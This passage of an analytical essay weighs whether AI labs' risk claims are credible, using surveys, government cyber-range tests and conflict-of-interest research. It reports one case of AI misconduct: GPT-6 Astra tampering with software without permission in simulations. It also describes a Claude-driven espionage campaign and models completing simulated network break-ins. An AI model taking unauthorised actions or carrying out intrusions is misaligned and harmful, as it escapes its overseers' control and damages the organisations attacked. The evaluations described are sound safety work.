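The most direct test would be to ask lab employees and outside experts the same questions about risk. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried something like this in 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at labs, universities and nonprofits, and 44 (38 percent) replied. The median respondent saw a 30 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

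The survey's 44 responses came from several organisations, with only a handful from each, so differences between employers could easily be due to who happened to reply. The survey also went only to people who worked on the dangers of AI. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that people in this field held such fears before ChatGPT made AI a big business.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 percent. Most of these researchers didn't work for a frontier lab. Many thought the danger worth taking seriously, but the median estimate was well below Hubinger's 10 percent or more within a decade.

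The largest recent study of risk specialists doesn't settle the matter either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 (20 percent) took part. The other 109 experts came through a public form and professional networks, so there is no response rate for them. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

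The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. "Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without coming anywhere near extinction. The estimates are therefore less similar to what the most worried lab employees say than they sound.

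Saeri and colleagues asked what kind of organisation each expert worked for, but report judgments of risk only for the whole group. Their breakdown by industry shows how vulnerable each industry is, not how experts working in it answered. Only nine of the experts worked for a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities, so splitting the results by employer would achieve little. If six of the nine gave a particular answer, the true share of all lab staff who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 93 percent.

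The study does show that people outside the labs can be very worried, though those who chose to take part may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. They cite a tournament in which participants estimated a roughly 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI this century. Hubinger's estimate for a single decade is more than three times as high. His job at a lab might explain some of that gap, but so might the selection effect or the timing of the tournament, which ended in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

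## What happened when outsiders tested the labs' danger claims?

Outsiders can check some of the labs' claims about what a particular model can do or what someone has already done with it, unlike answers to survey questions about human extinction. Four such claims drew wide attention between 2019 and 2026. The outside evidence on them ranges from repeated government tests to a few sentences from an official who wouldn't say which systems he meant.

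### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Some researchers suspected the company of seeking attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had also released a model in stages. OpenAI had no product to sell, but it would soon need outside money, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July.

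Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave the magazine a different reason for the caution. He said that if AI researchers ever built AGI, they would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create some if none existed. On this account, the release was partly practice, which could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then several outside researchers had reproduced the model in whole or in part, according to CSET, and one of them, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would publish his copy. So OpenAI could delay misuse only until someone else built the same model. OpenAI did say in August, in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, that it might hold back the full model if people misused the version it had just published.

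OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports the results of nine months of checking. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07, so most of the improvement since May was already public before the last release. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it couldn't be aware of everything.

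People could misuse GPT-2, as OpenAI warned, but OpenAI was wrong, or at least early, in expecting that they would. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and it never became an important tool for propagandists. Propagandists and spammers later took up language models, but they used far better ones. The delay also had a downside, because models like GPT-2 have good uses. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report on the episode, lists some, from helping programmers to finding bias in datasets.

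### The hacking campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected hackers using Claude to spy on organisations that September. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's report, attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the technical steps, while people occasionally told it to continue, stop or check its work. The hackers targeted at least 30 organisations and stole sensitive information from several. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China doesn't support hacking.

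When Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI, Yann LeCun, who was still at Meta, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." In the rest of his post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, LeCun said these people wanted to regulate open-source models "out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* links the charge to the one David Sacks had made a month earlier.

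LeCun's accusation is odd because the hackers had used a closed model. Anthropic was admitting that its safeguards had failed, which a legislator could easily take as a reason to regulate Anthropic. LeCun could answer that the company caught the hackers only because it can monitor its customers, and nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own computers. The report would then help the case against open models, which LeCun had spent years defending. But even if Anthropic wanted that result, it wouldn't follow that the company invented the attack.

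Security specialists had a better complaint, which was that Anthropic's report gave too little detail. Reports on break-ins usually include "indicators of compromise", traces that other organisations can look for on their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published none. Anthropic also didn't name the victims or explain how it had connected the hackers to China. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

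Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's investigation, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. If so, some outsiders could check the claim, because a firm that found the same traces in its own records would know the attack was real. Everyone else had to trust Anthropic or its partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shared some of the concerns about transparency but credited the company for disclosing the attack at all.

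Some parts of the claim are much easier to believe than others. The hackers probably used Claude, because a company has little reason to invent a story in which criminals get past its safeguards. The link to China depends on evidence that Anthropic left out of its report. Even if the figure of 80 to 90 percent is right, it is hard to interpret because it counts every step equally, regardless of importance. If the campaign took 1,000 steps and people did 100 of them, those 100 could include choosing every target.

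Later evidence supports the general claim that AI can do much of a hacker's work, though it doesn't confirm this campaign. By December 2026, CISA was warning about automated attack tools built on AI agents. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), CISA said these tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. That is consistent with what Beaumont said about familiar techniques and with Anthropic's main point that an AI can apply them with little help.

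### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said only selected partners could use it. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the New York Times, Thomas Friedman called the decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign". He imagined every criminal, terrorist group and small country being able to hack any major infrastructure.

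Altman called the announcement marketing. LeCun wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", as Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports. Altman was suggesting that Anthropic frightened people on purpose, whereas LeCun's accusation implies that Anthropic believed its own warnings.

Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* made a more detailed case against the claim, drawing partly on an essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus. Newport argued that the ability wasn't new, because Anthropic had said that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 serious flaws. Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known security test, up from 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid but incremental progress. One attack that Anthropic highlighted, on the Firefox browser, worked only with some common security features turned off.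 Newport also cited an experiment in which eight cheap models found a flaw that Anthropic had presented as proof of Mythos's skill.

The objection about Firefox is fair, since an attack on a weakened browser is limited evidence about the browser people actually use. The test scores are less reassuring than they look, because the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent. The objection based on the experiment with cheap models is the weakest. Aisle, the security company that ran it, gave the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, while Mythos had the much harder task of searching whole programs. A reader pointed this out under Newport's article, and added that a second experiment Newport mentioned was really the same one.

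Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until somebody can check it independently. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran such a check, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. The other is a "cyber range", a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The institute's range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

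Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute called this "a step up", which is more than Newport conceded, but warned that the simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute could say that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. Friedman's fear about major infrastructure therefore went well beyond the evidence available that April.

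OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to that of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The article also reports the institute's view that models increasingly gain skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of getting better at programming and working alone. A newer version of Mythos then did better than both GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

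| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weak defences) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
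| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (company with strong security controls) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. A model that finishes three of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, so the difference between three and six may be partly luck. The results on Zero Energy, which the institute published in December, are much less uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, which would be very unlikely if its true rate were below about 74 percent.

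Zero Energy was also a much harder test. The institute spent five months building it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The designers of earlier ranges had planted a weakness for the model to find, but this one had no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

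The result supports OpenAI's rating of the two Astra models. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. This is a far better risk claim than "terrifying" because outsiders can work out what would count against it. The AI Security Institute stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off the safeguards that restrict ordinary users. The test again had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

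A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, found clearer limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. The NCSC still took the advance seriously, and titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

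Anthropic was therefore right in April that AI had become much better at hacking, and less than eight months later other models had gone well beyond what the AI Security Institute could confirm about Mythos. The institute didn't check whether Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws. The companies and volunteers who maintain the software can best confirm that, one flaw at a time. The critics were right that cheap models were catching up, at least until February 2026. The institute found that the gap between open models and the leading ones had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would soon match Mythos.

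Outside testers also find problems that no company would want to advertise. In September the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that other people rely on, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's next claims about hacking concerned the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. Outsiders could check both results, but the attack on HAWK was easier to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that anyone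 can test a complete attack like that one by running its code. A subtler improvement, like the one on AES, may need a formal proof, and experts still have to check that the proof is about the right thing.

The next claim, in December, was much harder to check. On the 5th, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. But they didn't disclose the affected algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies said they would move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

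The announcement came after a confusing week. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on possible weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms, and many people mixed up the two findings. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, the companies' secrecy led to speculation. Some people online feared that banks would be exposed within days or weeks, while the labs were much calmer.

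A lab could still gain from such an announcement, because it makes the lab's unreleased models sound extraordinarily powerful. The companies also used it to argue against restrictions on their own cryptographic research. They said that labs in other countries are advancing too, and that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That may well be true, but a company that simply wanted to continue its research would say the same thing. Both companies also count banks and shops among their customers, so they would have had good reason to avoid a panic even if the danger were greater than they admitted.

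The best evidence that the discovery is real comes from Britain's NCSC. On 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it concerned algorithms in current use, but that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The US National Security Agency had issued a warning the day before, based on what AI companies had told it.

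Neither agency sells AI, so their confirmation is much stronger evidence than the companies' word. But it isn't fully independent. The NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't say how his agency had checked it. He also declined to say who had made the discovery, so the link to Anthropic and OpenAI comes from their joint statement. The news was also useful to the NCSC, which had been urging organisations to replace old encryption by set deadlines. Some of them treated the deadlines as optional, and Whitehouse told them they "aren't optional."

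It is therefore reasonable to believe that the weaknesses exist, but nobody outside a small group can say how serious they are. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the discoveries break any algorithm completely or only make it somewhat weaker than mathematicians thought. The companies have a good reason for their silence, because details that let outsiders check the claim might also help attackers, so a careful lab can publish less evidence when a finding of this kind is more dangerous.

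### Evaluators inside the labs

One way around this problem is to let a few outsiders see what the public can't. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR access much like an employee's. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove narrow pieces of information. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

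OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own conclusions, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These limits matter more for some claims than others. Readers lose little if a lab removes a customer's name or a technical detail that would help hackers, but they could misunderstand the whole report if it removes the result of the most worrying test. A month's delay may be harmless in a study of last year's model, but it could keep a warning from buyers of a model that goes on sale in the meantime. Reports would be easier to trust if evaluators always stated how much the company had removed, what kind of information it was and how long publication was delayed.

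The comparison with bank examiners is also generous to Anthropic. The law requires a bank to admit its examiners, whereas METR's staff are inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it. An evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason to avoid a quarrel. The arrangement could still show METR things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as whether what executives tell their colleagues about a danger matches what the company publishes. Jacob Coxon's critics wanted that evidence from him and didn't get it.

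METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In October, Mowshowitz reported that METR had questioned the method behind one of the company's risk reports while agreeing with its conclusion that the risk was low. Such criticism is useful because a lab can reach the right answer by a poor method while its models are still fairly safe, but the same method could give false reassurance about a more dangerous model later. The disagreement is also some evidence against the idea that people who worry about AI always push each other towards alarm, since METR could have used its doubts to argue that the risk was high.

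### Why no test can settle the question of extinction

All these checks work best on claims about what a model can do now. The AI Security Institute could give GPT-6.2 Astra a task, see whether it succeeded and repeat the test eleven times. Even such tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a model that fails to break into a network might have succeeded with more time or computing power. Mythos, for example, was still improving when it reached the computing limit the institute had set.

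Forecasts of what models will soon be able to do are harder to check, but they can eventually be compared with results. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then surpassed the revised projection too. The revision raised the implied growth in task length from almost threefold a year to almost sixfold. The institute, a government body that doesn't sell AI, had underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least at hacking.

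Tests like these can partly check Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might seize control of the internet, because the period he gave ends in September 2027. If tests by then show that no model is close to being able to do this, that will count against his judgment. But he said only that it *might* happen, so that result alone wouldn't prove him wrong.

Extinction can't be tested this way. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to check the forecasts, and if it didn't, our survival would be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and we start out thinking each equally likely to be right. If we are all still alive in ten years, the chance that the first person was right falls only from 50 percent to about 48.

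The answer also depends on much more than the models, because anyone forecasting extinction has to estimate whether future AI systems will have harmful goals, whether people will notice in time, what governments will do and whether anyone could stop an escaped system. Tests can provide evidence about some of these steps. If models regularly take actions that nobody authorised, as GPT-6 Astra did in simulations, one step in the argument becomes more plausible. But nobody has tested a superintelligence, and a model that can break into a simulated company is still far from being able to kill everyone.

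For the same reason, a lab that was right about hacking isn't necessarily right about extinction. Its success shows that its staff understand their models and don't always exaggerate, which should make its other warnings somewhat more credible. But people who are very good at measuring what a model does today can still be bad at predicting its effects on the world.

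## When is a speaker's motive a good reason to doubt a claim, and by how much?

Nobody can test a forecast of extinction, so people tend to judge the forecaster. Sacks, Altman and LeCun all responded to Anthropic's warnings by pointing to what the company stood to gain or questioning its judgment. Philosophers have long argued about when this kind of response is fair, and researchers in medicine and economics have measured how much a financial interest changes what experts say. None of the research described here studied companies that warn about their own products, so it applies only in part to AI labs.

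### Rejecting a claim because of its source

Rejecting a claim because the speaker would gain from it is called a circumstantial ad hominem. The *Fallacies* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the law. A critic may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but they could still be sound.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, defines the term differently. In his version, the critic points to a conflict between what a speaker says and does, and concludes that the speaker isn't sincere. In one of his examples, a child rejects a parent's advice not to smoke because the parent smokes. Newport's argument that the labs would stop work if they believed their warnings has the same form. So does an objection that Swoboda and colleagues report from the AI researcher Timnit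 Gebru, who questions the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

When a speaker's actions conflict with their advice, Walton suggests asking whether the speaker can explain the conflict, whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and how much the critic concludes from it. A parent who smokes but tells a child not to can explain that nicotine is addictive, and medical evidence about diseased lungs would count whoever presented it. The child can reasonably doubt the parent's sincerity but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless. The labs' explanation, that competitors keep them from stopping, resembles the parent's. A listener may find it weak and doubt the labs' sincerity, but that wouldn't show that AI is safe.

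The philosopher Abraham Kaplan, quoted in Ward's *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010), described the genetic fallacy as judging an assertion by its source instead of by the evidence or argument for it. Freud, for example, traced the belief that good people are rewarded after death to the helplessness of childhood, and concluded that nobody was justified in holding it. People who say that the fear of AI must be mistaken because it comes from science fiction or effective altruism are reasoning as Freud did.

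The origin of a belief does sometimes matter. Ward borrows the philosopher Larry Wright's example of a driver who thinks the car needs servicing because it makes a clunking noise. The noise caused the belief and is also evidence for it. Similarly, an engineer who becomes afraid after watching a model break into a company's network has evidence for that fear, so Goertzel had a point in asking whether Coxon was afraid before he joined the labs.

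Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, doubts that people commit the ad hominem fallacy as textbooks describe it. He asked a climate scientist about a slide's claim that nearly all criticism of climate predictions had backers with much to lose from new policies. The scientist agreed that he meant it as a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully. Hitchcock thinks such warnings are legitimate, though treating bias as proof of error would be a mistake.

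Newport's advice to discount the labs' claims until someone has checked them is a warning of this kind. LeCun came closer to the textbook mistake when he told Senator Murphy he was being played, because he dismissed the evidence as dubious without telling him what was wrong with it.

Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Bondy (2016) describes the opposite problem in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, where unjustified trust makes a fair objection seem weak. Calling a researcher a "doomer" may therefore damage his credibility even after everyone agrees that the label proves nothing, and a famous founder may keep an audience's trust after it learns how much he stands to gain.

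### Arguments and testimony

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, but not when they can check the argument or data themselves. *Fallacies of relevance*, a chapter of a logic textbook from Thompson Rivers University, gives the example of a defence lawyer who tells a jury that a witness once cheated on her taxes. The cheating is relevant because the jury must decide whether to believe the witness. If she had presented an argument instead, the jury could have judged it without knowing about her taxes.

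Bondy explains why a financial interest weakens testimony. We normally presume that people tell the truth, so someone's claim is some evidence that it is true. If we learn that the speaker has a reason to mislead us, that evidence shrinks or disappears. Even if it disappears, we are only back where we were before the speaker said anything, with no new reason to believe the opposite.

Many statements combine argument and testimony. When a lab publishes a report on its model's behaviour, readers can check whether the conclusions follow from the results. But they have to trust that the lab ran the tests as described and didn't leave out tests that gave different results. A lab can reduce the need for trust by publishing its code or letting outsiders repeat the tests.

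At first, outsiders have only a company's word for its claims about a particular model, but they can often check those claims once they get access. Before the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's interest in selling the model was a fair reason to doubt what the company said about the model's hacking ability. After the test, anyone who still doubted those claims needed to find fault with the institute's methods. Anthropic's interest was still a fair reason to doubt claims the institute hadn't checked, such as the number of flaws Mythos had found.

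Forecasts are harder to separate into argument and testimony. Anyone can examine Amodei's arguments for expecting AI to become much more powerful, such as the effect of more computing power. But others can't derive his estimate of a 25 percent chance of disaster from those arguments. The estimate is his judgment, and he may also be relying on what he has seen of unreleased models. His motives therefore give readers more reason to doubt the estimate than the arguments.

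A policy proposal is mostly argument, and whether limits on chip exports would slow Chinese labs, for example, doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits. But those profits are a good reason to look for policies Anthropic left out, because a company can make a sound case for one option while ignoring a better one that would cost it more. If the company says a rule would be too expensive for it to follow, that claim is testimony, so its motive is a reason to doubt the claim itself.

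A company can be penalized for making false statements in a legal filing, which makes Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins fairly trustworthy. The risk of a penalty adds much less credibility to the sentence about existential risk, which the company's lawyers had reason to include anyway.

### Do executives' schemes tell us anything about machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people spend too much time on the labs' motives. The online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a page called *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They write there that questions about what executives are up to "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". They think people should instead ask whether anyone can build an AI that would stay friendly after surpassing human intelligence.

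Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the labs' motives can't make a machine safer or more dangerous. But most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe, so motives matter to them. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this when they write that incentives "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs".

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on testimony, citing a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers and Lina Khan, who in 2023, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15 percent. They add that they warned against the race years before the labs existed, and told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. It is reasonable to point out that these people weren't selling AI, but if that makes their warnings more credible, a commercial motive makes a warning less credible. Yudkowsky and Soares have their own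 interests too, since they have a book to sell and work at a nonprofit that depends on donors who take their fears seriously.

Their best point about motives is that executives often downplay the danger. They write that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and children's safety, but left out the threat to human existence that he had blogged about in 2015.

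### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on how financial interests affect research, because companies and independent scientists often study the same products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the total number of trials at more than 8,000.

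| What the review compared | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95 percent interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
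| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 times as often | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first row implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this difference, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The sponsored studies did better than independent ones on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment) and about as well on most other standard measures of study quality. Checking a study's procedures would therefore not have revealed the bias.

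Companies might choose to sponsor studies of better drugs. To get around this problem, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, examined psychiatric trials that compared exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. In a draft of the paper, Oostrom reports that a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer paid for the trial. Much of this difference seems to arise because some results are never published. Oostrom thinks registering tr
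ial plans in advance may help, since others can then see which results are missing.

The pattern continues in recent work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. These were the most cited trials, though, and doctors may cite successes more than failures.

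A difference of 27 percent can make favourable trials much less reliable. Suppose that 50 of 100 drugs work, and that independent trials favour 40 of those 50 and 10 of the rest. A favourable trial is then right 80 percent of the time. If sponsorship adds 14 favourable results, all for drugs that don't work, that falls to about 63 percent. A favourable sponsored trial is still some evidence that the drug works, because a doctor would have given it a 50 percent chance before the trial.

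### When advisers admit their interest

Companies often disclose a conflict of interest so that listeners can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in an experiment that disclosure can backfire (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005). Cain describes the experiment in detail in his dissertation of the same name.

The experimenters recruited 147 students and asked some of them to estimate the value of coins in six jars. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more if their estimates were accurate. Other students were advisers. They examined the jars closely, learned that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was high, but the experimenters told the estimators this in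 only one of the two.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested an average of $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict the experimenters disclosed suggested $24.16. On average, advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their suggestions by $3.32 over their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict by more than $7.

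*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two possible reasons why advisers exaggerate more when listeners have been warned of their bias. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Listeners don't discount biased advice as much as they should. In a separate experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested figure that was far too high or too low. Telling them that someone had chosen the figure to mislead them didn't significantly change its effect on their answers.

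Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review later experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect, faced punishment or worked under strong professional norms. They object that these studies mostly made it obvious when an adviser had lied. In one study, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so anyone who gave a figure outside it was plainly being dishonest. A doctor who takes money from a drug company usually believes in the drug, and there is no such range to check the doctor's advice against. Cain and Banker think most conflicts of interest bias people unintentionally, as in the doctor's case.

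In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had to consider their reputations. They also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### How much of this applies to AI labs?

The drug research fits some of the labs' claims well. A lab gains when its model seems capable, just as a drug company gains when its drug seems to work. So when a lab says that its model is very good at finding security flaws, or that its safeguards work, the claim is a little like a sponsored trial of a drug's benefits. Both claims deserve some doubt until somebody else tests them.

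An admission that a model broke into other organisations' computers is more like a drug company's report of side effects. The Cochrane review provides very little evidence about those, because the interval in its third row is so wide that sponsorship could make reported harms look either better or worse. Predictions of extinction don't resemble a drug trial. The finding about conclusions may still apply to all the labs' research, since a lab that summarises its own results can make them sound better than they are. Readers are therefore safer relying on the results than on the summary.

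The coin-jar experiments raise a different worry, which is that labs may exaggerate because everyone already knows they have a conflict of interest. If they expect people to dismiss a warning as hype, they may make it more dramatic to compensate. They may also feel less responsible for misleading investors who have read 90 pages of risk factors. Nobody has shown that either happens at a frontier lab, and the effect may be weaker there. The students in the experiments were anonymous and played for a few dollars, while Amodei has to answer for his statements for years and has competitors who are eager to show that he was wrong.

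These restraints work much better for some claims than for others. If a lab exaggerates what its current model can do, testers may expose it within weeks. An executive who believes the risk of extinction is 5 percent can say 15 percent with little fear of being caught, because plausible estimates vary so widely. He may not even notice that he is exaggerating.

The labs' case is also harder to correct for than the students'. The advisers with a conflict always gained from a higher estimate, so a sensible listener could subtract a few dollars. A lab can gain from either exaggerating or understating danger, and listeners often can't tell which incentive is stronger. When they can't, they should be less certain of the lab's estimate, but they have no good reason to adjust it up or down.

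### Putting numbers on the doubt

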